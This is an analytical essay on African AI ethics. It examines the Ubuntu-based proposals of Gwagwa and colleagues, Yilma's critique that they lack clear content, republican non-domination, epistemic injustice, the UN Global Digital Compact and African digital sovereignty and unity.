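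The contrast with individual autonomy matters most for AI. In medical ethics, respecting autonomy usually means accepting a decision that a person makes without undue pressure. The paper prefers a relational account from the philosopher Polycarp Ikuenobe, in which the community helps or guides a person to "choose freely the requisite goods for achieving one's life plan". Other people contribute knowledge and support, but the individual still chooses.

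Gwagwa and colleagues argue that Ubuntu should reinforce the existing principles rather than replace them. It would help people put justice and solidarity into practice in places with a history of exclusion. Among the values they discuss, generosity, hospitality and compassion are clearly virtues, consensus is a procedure (they cite the traditional politics of the Ashanti in Ghana), and harmony and the common good are outcomes, though they do not sort them neatly this way themselves. Their tone is sometimes more radical. At one point they call the search for universal principles neither healthy nor efficient while billions of people have no part in it. They seem to be objecting to who takes part, since they keep the principles in their conclusion.

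### A village that disagrees about its data

Suppose a company asks a farming village for soil records, harvest figures and photographs of crops to train a disease detector. At a meeting, everyone agrees except one woman. Gwagwa and colleagues do not discuss a case like this, so the analysis here extends their ideas.

On the standard view of consent, the company leaves out her records and uses the rest. This is simple and often right, but it protects her less than it seems to, because her neighbours' pest and soil data reveal a good deal about her field, just as a relative's genetic data would reveal something about her health.

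A village that takes consensus seriously would first find out why she refuses. Perhaps she fears that the company will tell a lender about her bad harvests. The village could then insist that the contract ban sharing data with lenders. She might then agree, and everybody else would have a better contract too. Sabelo Mhlambi, whose work on Ubuntu the paper draws on, accepted that this takes time. In an interview reported by the Berkman Klein Center (2020), he said that a process seeking fairness and consensus "is always going to be slow".

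If she still refuses, relational autonomy seems to protect her. The village may advise her and try to persuade her, but she has to choose freely, so her records stay out. But the paper also reports, without objecting, the idea that individuals must subject themselves to their community to qualify for personhood. A village head could cite this to treat her refusal as a moral failing. The paper does not settle which idea should take priority.

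Other writing on Ubuntu does not settle the question either. *The ethics of artificial intelligence, UNESCO and the African Ubuntu perspective* (van Norren, 2022) describes Ubuntu as favouring openness within the group over individual privacy, along with stronger privacy for the group as a whole. That could work for soil samples but could be disastrous for HIV results, because the neighbours may be the very people a patient wants to keep the result from.

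Human rights law handles the last step better. As Pizzi, Romanoff and Engelhardt explain, it allows limits on certain rights only if they are lawful, serve a legitimate aim, and are necessary and proportionate. A crop disease tool would hardly ever need one unwilling farmer's records, but tracing a deadly outbreak might. Ubuntu could then guide how the village reaches its decision, while rights limit what it may do to her. This fits the paper's aim of reinforcing shared principles, although Ubuntu alone does not decide the hardest part of the case.

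Ubuntu has more to add in the reverse case, where a man wants to sell his genetic data and his whole family objects. If only individual consent counts, he may sell. Nyamnjoh (2025), in *Beyond a buzzword*, describes how relational approaches challenge this model, because data about one person affects others and is often valuable only in combination with theirs. On this view, the relatives have a claim of their own. Feminist ethics also supports this conclusion, so it does not depend on Ubuntu.

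If men own a village's land and run its meetings, a decision attributed to the community may reflect only the men's views. Nyamnjoh discusses work by Mensah and van Wynsberghe, who use African feminist ethics to criticise patriarchal readings of Ubuntu. Gwagwa and colleagues want action against sexism but do not consider that communal decision-making might be a source of it.

### Whether Ubuntu is African enough and clear enough

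Gwagwa and colleagues anticipate the objection that Africa is not homogeneous, and reply that sub-Saharan countries share a history of foreign domination and a broadly communitarian culture. They also blame a "neoliberal divisive agenda" for the insistence on difference, and point to what African Americans achieved through solidarity in the civil rights struggle. The shared history is real, but blaming an agenda questions the critics' motives and doesn't show what people in Senegal or Ethiopia believe. Gwagwa and colleagues also waver on how widely Ubuntu applies, saying at one point that it describes morality "in Africa, or at least in southern Africa".

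Yilma makes the point much more forcefully. Metz's definition of African ethics leaves out about a dozen North African countries, which would include Tunisia, where one of the two workshops took place. Evidence of ubuntu's influence is mixed even in South Africa. Ubuntu appeared in the interim constitution after apartheid but not in the final one, and one empirical study found that it played no significant role in the Truth and Reconciliation Commission. Yilma also mentions xenophobic attacks on African migrants there, but these are weak evidence compared with the constitutional history, because people everywhere fall short of the ethics they profess.

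An alternative is to start with the philosophy of a single people. *AI4people*, an article named after the European framework, compares that framework with the philosophy of the Ga of Accra. This avoids generalizing about the whole continent, but a regulator could hardly repeat the comparison for every people in Africa.

Yilma's other main objection is that nobody has specified what Ubuntu requires. Yilma criticises Gwagwa and colleagues, among others, for listing values (solidarity, harmony, hospitality and consensus) that are too generic. Official texts are not much clearer. In 2021 the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights named Ubuntu and "communitarian ethos" as separate values, although Ubuntu is communitarian at its core. UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, from the same year, has a passage on interconnected societies that its drafters meant to reflect Ubuntu, Buddhism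 and Taoism together. Existing methods for building values into technology need values with clear content, and "a person is a person through others" gives engineers little guidance.

The 2022 paper concedes that questions remain about how to apply Ubuntu. It turns to Ubuntu because the existing principles are too open to interpretation, but an ethic meant to guide their interpretation has to be more definite than they are. Ubuntu is not yet more definite, at least in the form the paper gives it. A defender could reply that "fairness" is vague too, and that engineers have had to work out definitions of it, but this does not make Ubuntu definite enough to guide how such principles are interpreted.

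### Ubuntu in African AI strategies

If Ubuntu were a widely shared basis for AI ethics in Africa, one would expect African governments to draw on it in their publications. Yilma checked the five national strategies available in English and several continental documents. Mauritius (2018) mentions a code of ethics but does not set one out. Egypt's strategy (2019) has no ethical framework, and its 2023 charter interprets international guidelines such as the OECD's. Ghana (2022) plans to spread existing international guidance, and Rwanda (2023) promises practical guidelines but does not indicate that they will draw on Rwandan ethics.

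Yilma's one exception, Benin (2023), is indirect. The strategy never mentions Ubuntu, but it lists "people, the planet, prosperity, peace" and solidarity among the concepts that AI systems should respect. However, people, planet, prosperity and peace are four of the five headings of the United Nations' 2030 development agenda, which is a likelier source. If the list came from there, none of the five strategies draws on Ubuntu.

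The African Union's 2024 strategy mentions Ubuntu once, in a statement that future ethics guidelines should respect "values such as Ubuntu". Yilma calls the mention casual and reads "respect" as a promise to keep AI from damaging African values, not to base the rules on them. An earlier white paper from the Union's development agency had called for defining African AI ethics, but the final strategy dropped the idea. An April 2025 draft study for the African Commission did not take up the task either, leaving it to unspecified "African stakeholders".

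Yilma acknowledges that five strategies are a small sample. It omits the French-language strategies of Algeria and Senegal. One explanation for Ubuntu's absence is that ministries for digital affairs led much of the drafting and often used foreign guidelines as models, which is roughly what Gwagwa and colleagues would predict if the Global North dominates the discussion. But the absence does count against their claim that Ubuntu informs most African subcultures, since Yilma cites research describing Ubuntu as prominent in Rwanda and present in Ghana, and neither government used it.

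Yilma places all this within a debate about epistemic injustice, the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for wronging people as knowers. Yilma is concerned with testimonial injustice, in which listeners give a speaker less credit because of who the speaker is. On this view, ignoring an ethical idea because it comes from Africa is an injustice, whatever the idea's merits. Yilma does not try to prove that this happened, and UNESCO's case is mixed, since six of the 24 experts who drafted its recommendation were African. Whether or not it did, Yilma concludes that adding the word "Ubuntu" to a document does not correct an injustice unless someone works out what the word requires.

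### Using the word without changing the rules

On the blog Afrika Techno Policy, Nyamnjoh describes a similar problem in academic writing. Authors often raise an issue such as bias or data colonialism, introduce Ubuntu as a communal alternative, and praise care and solidarity without showing that Ubuntu would lead to a different decision or institution. In an abstract for an October 2025 seminar, Nyamnjoh warned that uncritical use of Ubuntu risks tokenism.

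Nyamnjoh does not single out the 2022 paper, but the description fits it fairly well, because the paper diagnoses exclusion in detail while its proposals for Ubuntu stay at the level of values. Africa Is Country's *The stories shaping Africa’s AI future* (2026) makes a related criticism, that Ubuntu at its weakest adds to the vocabulary of AI ethics without changing who controls infrastructure, capital and standards. The 2022 paper expresses the hope that including African values will make AI more accessible and less harmful, but it does not explain how a change in the discussion would move money or computing power. Calls to bring Ubuntu into AI ethics continue, including Primus's *Why Africa Needs an Ubuntu-Inspired AI Framework* (February 2026).

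Nyamnjoh's best examples concern consent and privacy. In these areas, some authors propose a data commons, in which a community governs its data as a shared resource instead of each person selling it separately. A village could write this arrangement into a contract with a company, provided that it also agreed on what happens when someone refuses.

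## Digital domination, epistemic injustice and African unity

From 2023 Gwagwa wrote less about shared values and more about bargaining power. A village, for example, can hold out for a good contract only if the company needs its agreement. His central concept became domination, which he took from the philosopher Philip Pettit.

### Domination in Pettit's sense

In Pettit's republican theory, a person dominates others by holding arbitrary power over their choices, even if he never uses it. The usual example is a slave with a kind master. Pettit considers the slave unfree even though the master never interferes, because everything the slave does depends on the master's continued goodwill. A theory that equates freedom with being left alone would have to call the slave free. Power is arbitrary when the people under it cannot control it. A tax law interferes with citizens, but it need not dominate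 them if they can challenge it in court and vote out the government that passed it.

Suppose a health ministry keeps its patient records on a foreign company's servers. Even if the service runs perfectly for twenty years, the company could raise its prices or withdraw at any time, and the ministry could do little about it. Pettit's theory counts this dependence itself as a loss of freedom, so Gwagwa can use the theory to object to digital arrangements before anything has gone wrong.

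Gwagwa and Mollema (2024), in *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, distinguish between violating people's choices and vitiating them. A violation is an intentional restriction, as when a government orders an app store to remove an opposition newspaper. Vitiation makes options unavailable by accident. For example, a phone maker that leaves the letters ɛ and ɔ off its keyboards vitiates the choices of people who write in Twi, a Ghanaian language, probably without having thought about them.

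Digital systems can also reduce domination. *Digital Domination* (2025) describes an argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that algorithms remove the need for human discretion in applying laws. A clerk who has to follow a computed result cannot demand a bribe for a better one. Sparks and Jayaram accept that algorithms could also make domination worse, and much depends on who controls them. If a foreign vendor can change the algorithm and citizens cannot question it, the vendor now has the discretion that the clerk used to have.

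### States that make AI rules and states that take them

Gwagwa and his co-author Warmhold Mollema, also at Utrecht, argue that a few powers make the rules for AI and the rest of the world follows them. The United States dominates the digital market in platforms and software, China in infrastructure and Europe in legislation. Their regulation roughly aims at free markets in the United States, social control in China and fundamental rights in the European Union (EU). None of the three designed its approach with African countries in mind, but African countries depend on all of them too much to ignore their rules.

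Colonial governments set a precedent by replacing people's legal concepts as well as their rulers. Mollema (2024), in *Decolonial AI as Disenclosure*, cites the philosopher Uchenna Okeja, who calls this a "conceptual adjustment program" in which written law displaced custom and monogamy displaced polygamy. Mollema uses "AI colonialism" to describe how AI development and deployment continue, worsen or create injustices typical of colonial rule. In their joint paper, Gwagwa and Mollema are more cautious. They treat colonialism as an illuminating metaphor and do not argue that exporting legislation is colonialism outright. Their caution seems right, as no European army enforces data law in Nairobi, but they are still tempted to compare today's rule-making with the Berlin Conference of 1884, where European powers partitioned Africa.

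Their main example of exported legislation is the EU's AI Act, and their account of it is out of date. They write that it passed on 9 December 2023 and would be operational in April 2026. Negotiators reached a political agreement that December, the EU adopted the Act in spring 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its obligations apply in stages, beginning with bans on certain uses in February 2025. The correction does little to weaken the argument, because the Act applies to foreign companies that sell AI in the EU.

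### Cultural imposition and hermeneutical injustice

Cultural imposition means forcing one society's values, customs or rules on another. Both foreign laws and foreign products can do this. Developers train chatbots mainly on Western text, so the answers carry Western assumptions to people elsewhere. Gwagwa and Mollema quote a warning from research on Nigeria that chatbots with a gender could impose new expectations on women, much as colonial rule eroded indigenous women's rights. They object that people have to absorb Western values to use a tool they increasingly need, not that the values are wrong in themselves.

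Miranda Fricker uses the term "hermeneutical injustice" for cases where an important part of people's experience is left out of shared understanding because their group has had little part in making shared concepts. Gwagwa and Mollema describe two ways AI leads to it. The first is through exported laws, whose makers present the standards in them for what counts as knowledge or as a serious risk as universal. For example, a Zambian regulator who copies a European list of high-risk uses might have no category for a harm that local farmers could name. The second is through direct use, when an AI system presents one outlook as beyond doubt to a person who sees things differently.

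One of their examples is a system that does not recognise indigenous concepts about the local environment. They do not develop it, but suppose a herder asks a chatbot when to move the cattle, and describes the pasture with a word that covers the state of the grass, the season and who has the right to graze there. The chatbot interprets the word as "dry grass" and recommends buying feed. The herder can ask again in English, but the question then omits the grazing rights, which may be the deciding factor. Such failures are likely because developers train AI tools primarily in English, Chinese or European languages, as The Star's *Africa emerges as new arena in US-China competition over artificial intelligence* (2026) notes.

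The case contains all three forms of domination that Gwagwa and Mollema identify:

- **Digital domination**, a term from Uğur Aytaç's work on social media. The provider decides in advance how people can interact with the model, and the herder has no say. Gwagwa and Mollema class this as a violation.
- **Suppression of local AI.** Building a rival model costs too much, so people have to accept the assumptions in the foreign one. This is vitiation.
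- **Loss of concepts.** If younger herders ask only the questions that a chatbot can answer, the word for the pasture may fall out of use. This is vitiation too.

The classification is shaky because a provider that has never heard of the word has not restricted anyone on purpose, so the misreading looks more like vitiation. For Pettit, vitiation reduces freedom but is not domination, because it does not subject anyone to another person's will. The charge of domination is more convincing if it rests on control, since the provider can change the model whenever it likes and the herder cannot make the provider change it.

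The herder's case also stretches Fricker's concept of hermeneutical injustice. Her best-known example is sexual harassment before the term existed, when women lacked a shared way to understand and explain what was happening to them. The herder and the neighbours understand the pasture well, and only the chatbot and its makers lack the concept. The philosopher Gaile Pohlhaus uses a separate term, "willful hermeneutical ignorance", for cases where powerful groups refuse to use concepts that others have already worked out. Gwagwa and Mollema also define hermeneutical injustice as disqualifying people as knowers, which is closer to Fricker's definition of epistemic injustice in general.

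Fricker's concept fits the global debate about AI better. If nearly everyone who decides what counts as an AI risk lives in a rich country, they may overlook harms familiar in Africa. Gwagwa and Mollema mention the misinformation that circulated in Kenya before large language models existed. They expect such harms to be worse where regulation and technical defences are less developed. People can miss this when the debate is between those who fear human extinction and those who worry about bias in Western cities.

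### Two principles for the Global Digital Compact

The Global Digital Compact, adopted in September 2024, is a non-binding United Nations agreement on digital cooperation and AI governance. Gwagwa and Mollema wanted it to be based on two principles.

The first is "recognitive consensus on key substantive benefits and harms". States would have to identify the benefits and harms that cross borders, without treating any one region's list as universal. The topics include data flows, control over computing power, AI's use of energy and water, and groups' rights over their data. States would also weigh catastrophic risks against present harms by their probability and consequences, regardless of who raises them. The resulting rules would be broad, leaving the detail to each region.

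The second is "procedural consensus on global coordination and essential standards". Once states had recognised the problems, they would write standards for AI safety and deployment together with companies, academics and civil society. Regions could adapt the standards to their circumstances. An institution coordinated by the UN would enforce them, or its members would at least commit to rebuking those who broke them. The EU could contribute its expertise but could not be both a participant and the arbiter.

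Gwagwa and Mollema are inconsistent about how strong this institution should be. They describe a limited role for the UN that leaves the existing, open system of internet governance in place, but later say their principles require "binding or strongly steering" mechanisms. Consensus also gives a veto to the United States and China, the states it is supposed to restrain. Teaching a chatbot the herder's word would take recordings, text, engineers and money, which neither principle would provide. Gwagwa and Mollema present developing local AI as a fallback if global consensus fails, but it looks more like the main remedy.

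### Whether copying European law is imposition

Many governments adopt rules modelled on European ones without being forced to. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the "de jure Brussels Effect". Gwagwa and Mollema reply that countries in the Global South must either comply or give up the trade. This claim is too strong, because a start-up that sells only in Nairobi does not have to follow the AI Act, and a parliament may copy a European statute because it is well drafted. If the parliament can amend or repeal the law later, copying it is not domination by Pettit's test.

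Copying European law comes closer to imposition when Europe attaches a reward that it alone controls. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, personal data flows most easily to countries whose laws the European Commission has judged adequate, and the Commission can withdraw that judgement. A government may therefore copy willingly and still have little control over the terms. *Digital Sovereignty in Africa* describes setting global legal standards as part of the EU's strategy for digital sovereignty. There is also a practical objection to copying, even without coercion. MyJoyOnline quotes a Dr Soulé, who warned against merely replicating foreign templates and preferred to combine them with indigenous knowledge.

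The division into makers and takers also leaves out bargaining. *The United States, China, and AI Competition in Africa* shows governments choosing among partners in agriculture, using American start-ups and technical innovation alongside Chinese infrastructure and training. A supplier has less power over a government that can switch to another, which matters a great deal on a republican view. However, the ability to switch gives a government more influence over its contracts than over international rules.

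### Human rights and the choice of the UN

Gwagwa and Mollema reject Western universalism, yet they want the Compact to reinforce international human rights and the UN to run the process. These positions are compatible if the complaint is about how a rule became universal, since a rule that Africans helped to agree differs from one that Europeans wrote and declared valid for everyone. On this reading, their best example is the 1993 World Conference on Human Rights in Vienna, where African governments took part in the agreement. Their other example, the Universal Declaration of 1948, is much weaker, because most of Africa was still under colonial rule and had no vote.

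But a republican should also want people to be able to contest a rule after their governments have agreed to it. Gwagwa and Mollema write that, once a UN framework exists, AI rules should be judged by their legal validity "and not subjected to normative inquiry". Taken literally, this would stop anyone from objecting that a valid rule is unjust, an objection that critics of colonial law had to make. Gwagwa and Mollema may only have meant that settled law gives states certainty.

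They also say the Compact is "probably not" the ideal place for these discussions, because it is the product of a structurally unjust world. They still think it shows the need for an agreement.

### The adopted Compact and its follow-up

The UN had already adopted the Compact when the paper appeared in November 2024, although Gwagwa and Mollema write as if the negotiations lay ahead. *Towards an Inclusive Digital Future*, from CIPIT, the Nairobi centre where Gwagwa once worked, cites their paper and describes the outcome. States and other parties are to connect everyone to the internet, teach digital skills, build shared public infrastructure and develop AI governance with transparency and human oversight by 2030. Inclusive participation, equitable access and human rights online and offline are among the Compact's principles.

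This is a step towards a shared list of benefits and harms, since it recognises the digital divide and the needs of developing countries. But in CIPIT's summary, most of the commitments concern people who have too little technology, while Gwagwa and Mollema are at least as worried about the assumptions that come with it.

The Compact is further from Gwagwa and Mollema's principle on procedure, because it cannot bind anyone. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance to carry out the Compact's AI commitments, with the first Dialogue planned for Geneva in July 2026. Both give African countries a place in the discussion, but neither can impose a standard or penalise a state. This resembles the policy scholar Cameron Kerry's recommendation that the UN act as a facilitator instead of a policymaker, which Gwagwa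 and Mollema had explicitly rejected.

CIPIT suggests dedicated funding for public digital systems, possibly through a digital development tax, so that African countries can build the data and AI capabilities they lack. That would address the cost of local AI more directly than either principle. Whitehead (2026), in *Pan-African Research Consortium Launches 4-Year AI Governance Project to Centre African Values*, reports that African and European organisations began a research project on the values themselves, outside the UN, in June 2026.

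### Digital sovereignty and African governments

Gwagwa had already written about domination by African governments in *Re-imagining Africa's sovereignty in a digitally interdependent world*, a May 2023 essay with Townsend for the journal *Global Policy*. They discuss digital sovereignty, the ability of a state or group of states to govern the data, infrastructure and digital services its people depend on. They accept that Africans have good reasons to want this, given China's hold on the continent's data infrastructure and the power of American platforms. But some governments use the language of sovereignty and decolonization to extend their own control.

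Gwagwa and Townsend's example is Senegal, which opened a Chinese-built data centre in June 2021 (the essay misdates this to 2022). President Macky Sall ordered officials to move all government data there from foreign servers. The government called this sovereignty, while they think it really strengthened China's economic interests. Both could be true. Servers in Senegal come more fully under Senegalese law, but that law protects citizens only if it also restrains the government. The University of Oxford's *Rethinking Digital Sovereignty* argues more broadly that measures such as storing data locally do not by themselves change the deeper structures of power.

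Gwagwa and Townsend propose replacing the idea of sovereignty as separation with a relational one, drawing on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young. On this view, people govern themselves when nobody dominates them in their relations with others and when they take part in the institutions that regulate those relations. A country can therefore depend on others and still be free, as long as it has a say in the terms. Utrecht University's *A manifesto for African digital sovereignty* summarises Gwagwa's argument, though its title gives little indication of his warnings about African governments.

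The essay recommends that African countries adapt their constitutional values to digital life and write policies that suit local conditions, with companies and civil society helping governments set the rules. It also recommends that the African Union strengthen its cooperation with the EU on cyber governance and with the United States on African languages.

The last recommendation fits badly with the later paper. In 2023 Gwagwa and Townsend called the EU's data protection and AI proposals "ethically desirable and normatively justified", and wanted European help in reducing Chinese and Russian influence. Eighteen months later Gwagwa and Mollema treated the spread of EU rules as an imposition. Replacing Chinese influence with European influence would not end domination, but the two positions are consistent if Africans choose European ideas for themselves through the African Union. The change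 of emphasis is still considerable.

### From Ubuntu to unity

African states also negotiate separately. Gwagwa and Townsend quote Christopher Gore on climate talks, where the number and diversity of African governments make a common position nearly impossible. They see the same weakness in digital governance. Gwagwa took up this problem in his December 2024 doctoral thesis, *Re-imagining African Unity in a Digitally Interdependent World*.

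The thesis turns from Ubuntu to unity partly because African ethical and political philosophy has explored unity less than Ubuntu. Unity also suits the problem better, because a continent that depends on foreign algorithms and data systems needs an account of how its states and peoples can act together, and Ubuntu is mainly about how people should treat each other. Gwagwa looks for such an account in the history of Pan-Africanism, the movement for solidarity among Africans and people of African descent.

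However, Gwagwa criticises African leaders who use the idea of unity to stay in power and suppress human rights, sometimes aligning with China and Russia in ways that compromise real digital sovereignty. Zimbabwe's ruling party, for example, absorbed the main opposition party under the Unity Accord of 1987, after years of state violence in the region where the opposition had most support.

Gwagwa's answer is to rebuild unity as non-domination, in a form that balances communal and individual values. The reasoning can be spelled out in three steps:

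1. Unity is valuable because people who act together can resist a power that none of them could resist alone.
2. It defeats this purpose if it puts them under the arbitrary power of their own leaders.
3. Genuine unity therefore requires that members can challenge what others do in its name.

On this view, it is wrong for a foreign company to be able to change the systems Africans depend on without answering to them, and equally wrong for a president to shut down the internet during a protest and call the critics enemies of unity. Colonialism does not excuse the president's actions, and the company remains responsible for its own even if the president bought its product. The idea also helps with the case of the farming village that wanted to share its data despite one woman's refusal. The village might outvote her on some matters, but she would need a real way to contest the decision, which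 the Ubuntu paper had not guaranteed.

The principle of non-domination can explain what is wrong with the present arrangement without appealing to African unity. The best reason to add unity is bargaining power, because 55 African Union members negotiating together would have a better chance of changing the arrangement than any one of them alone.

Some of the institutions for this now exist. iAfrica reports that Smart Africa, a nonprofit, established an Africa AI Council in November 2025 to pool resources. There are also plans for an African Digital Compact, although Digital Watch's *African priorities for the Global Digital Compact* notes a significant tension between its goals and the resources available. A $60 billion Africa AI Fund, announced in Kigali in April 2025, is to include 12,000 Nvidia processors for centres in the continent's four biggest economies and Morocco. A ministry in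 Malawi that rented computing power from one of these centres might have no more control over the centre than over an American one. By Gwagwa's standard, the arrangement would count as unity only if the smaller countries had a say in prices and access, and if their citizens could challenge how their own governments used the machines.
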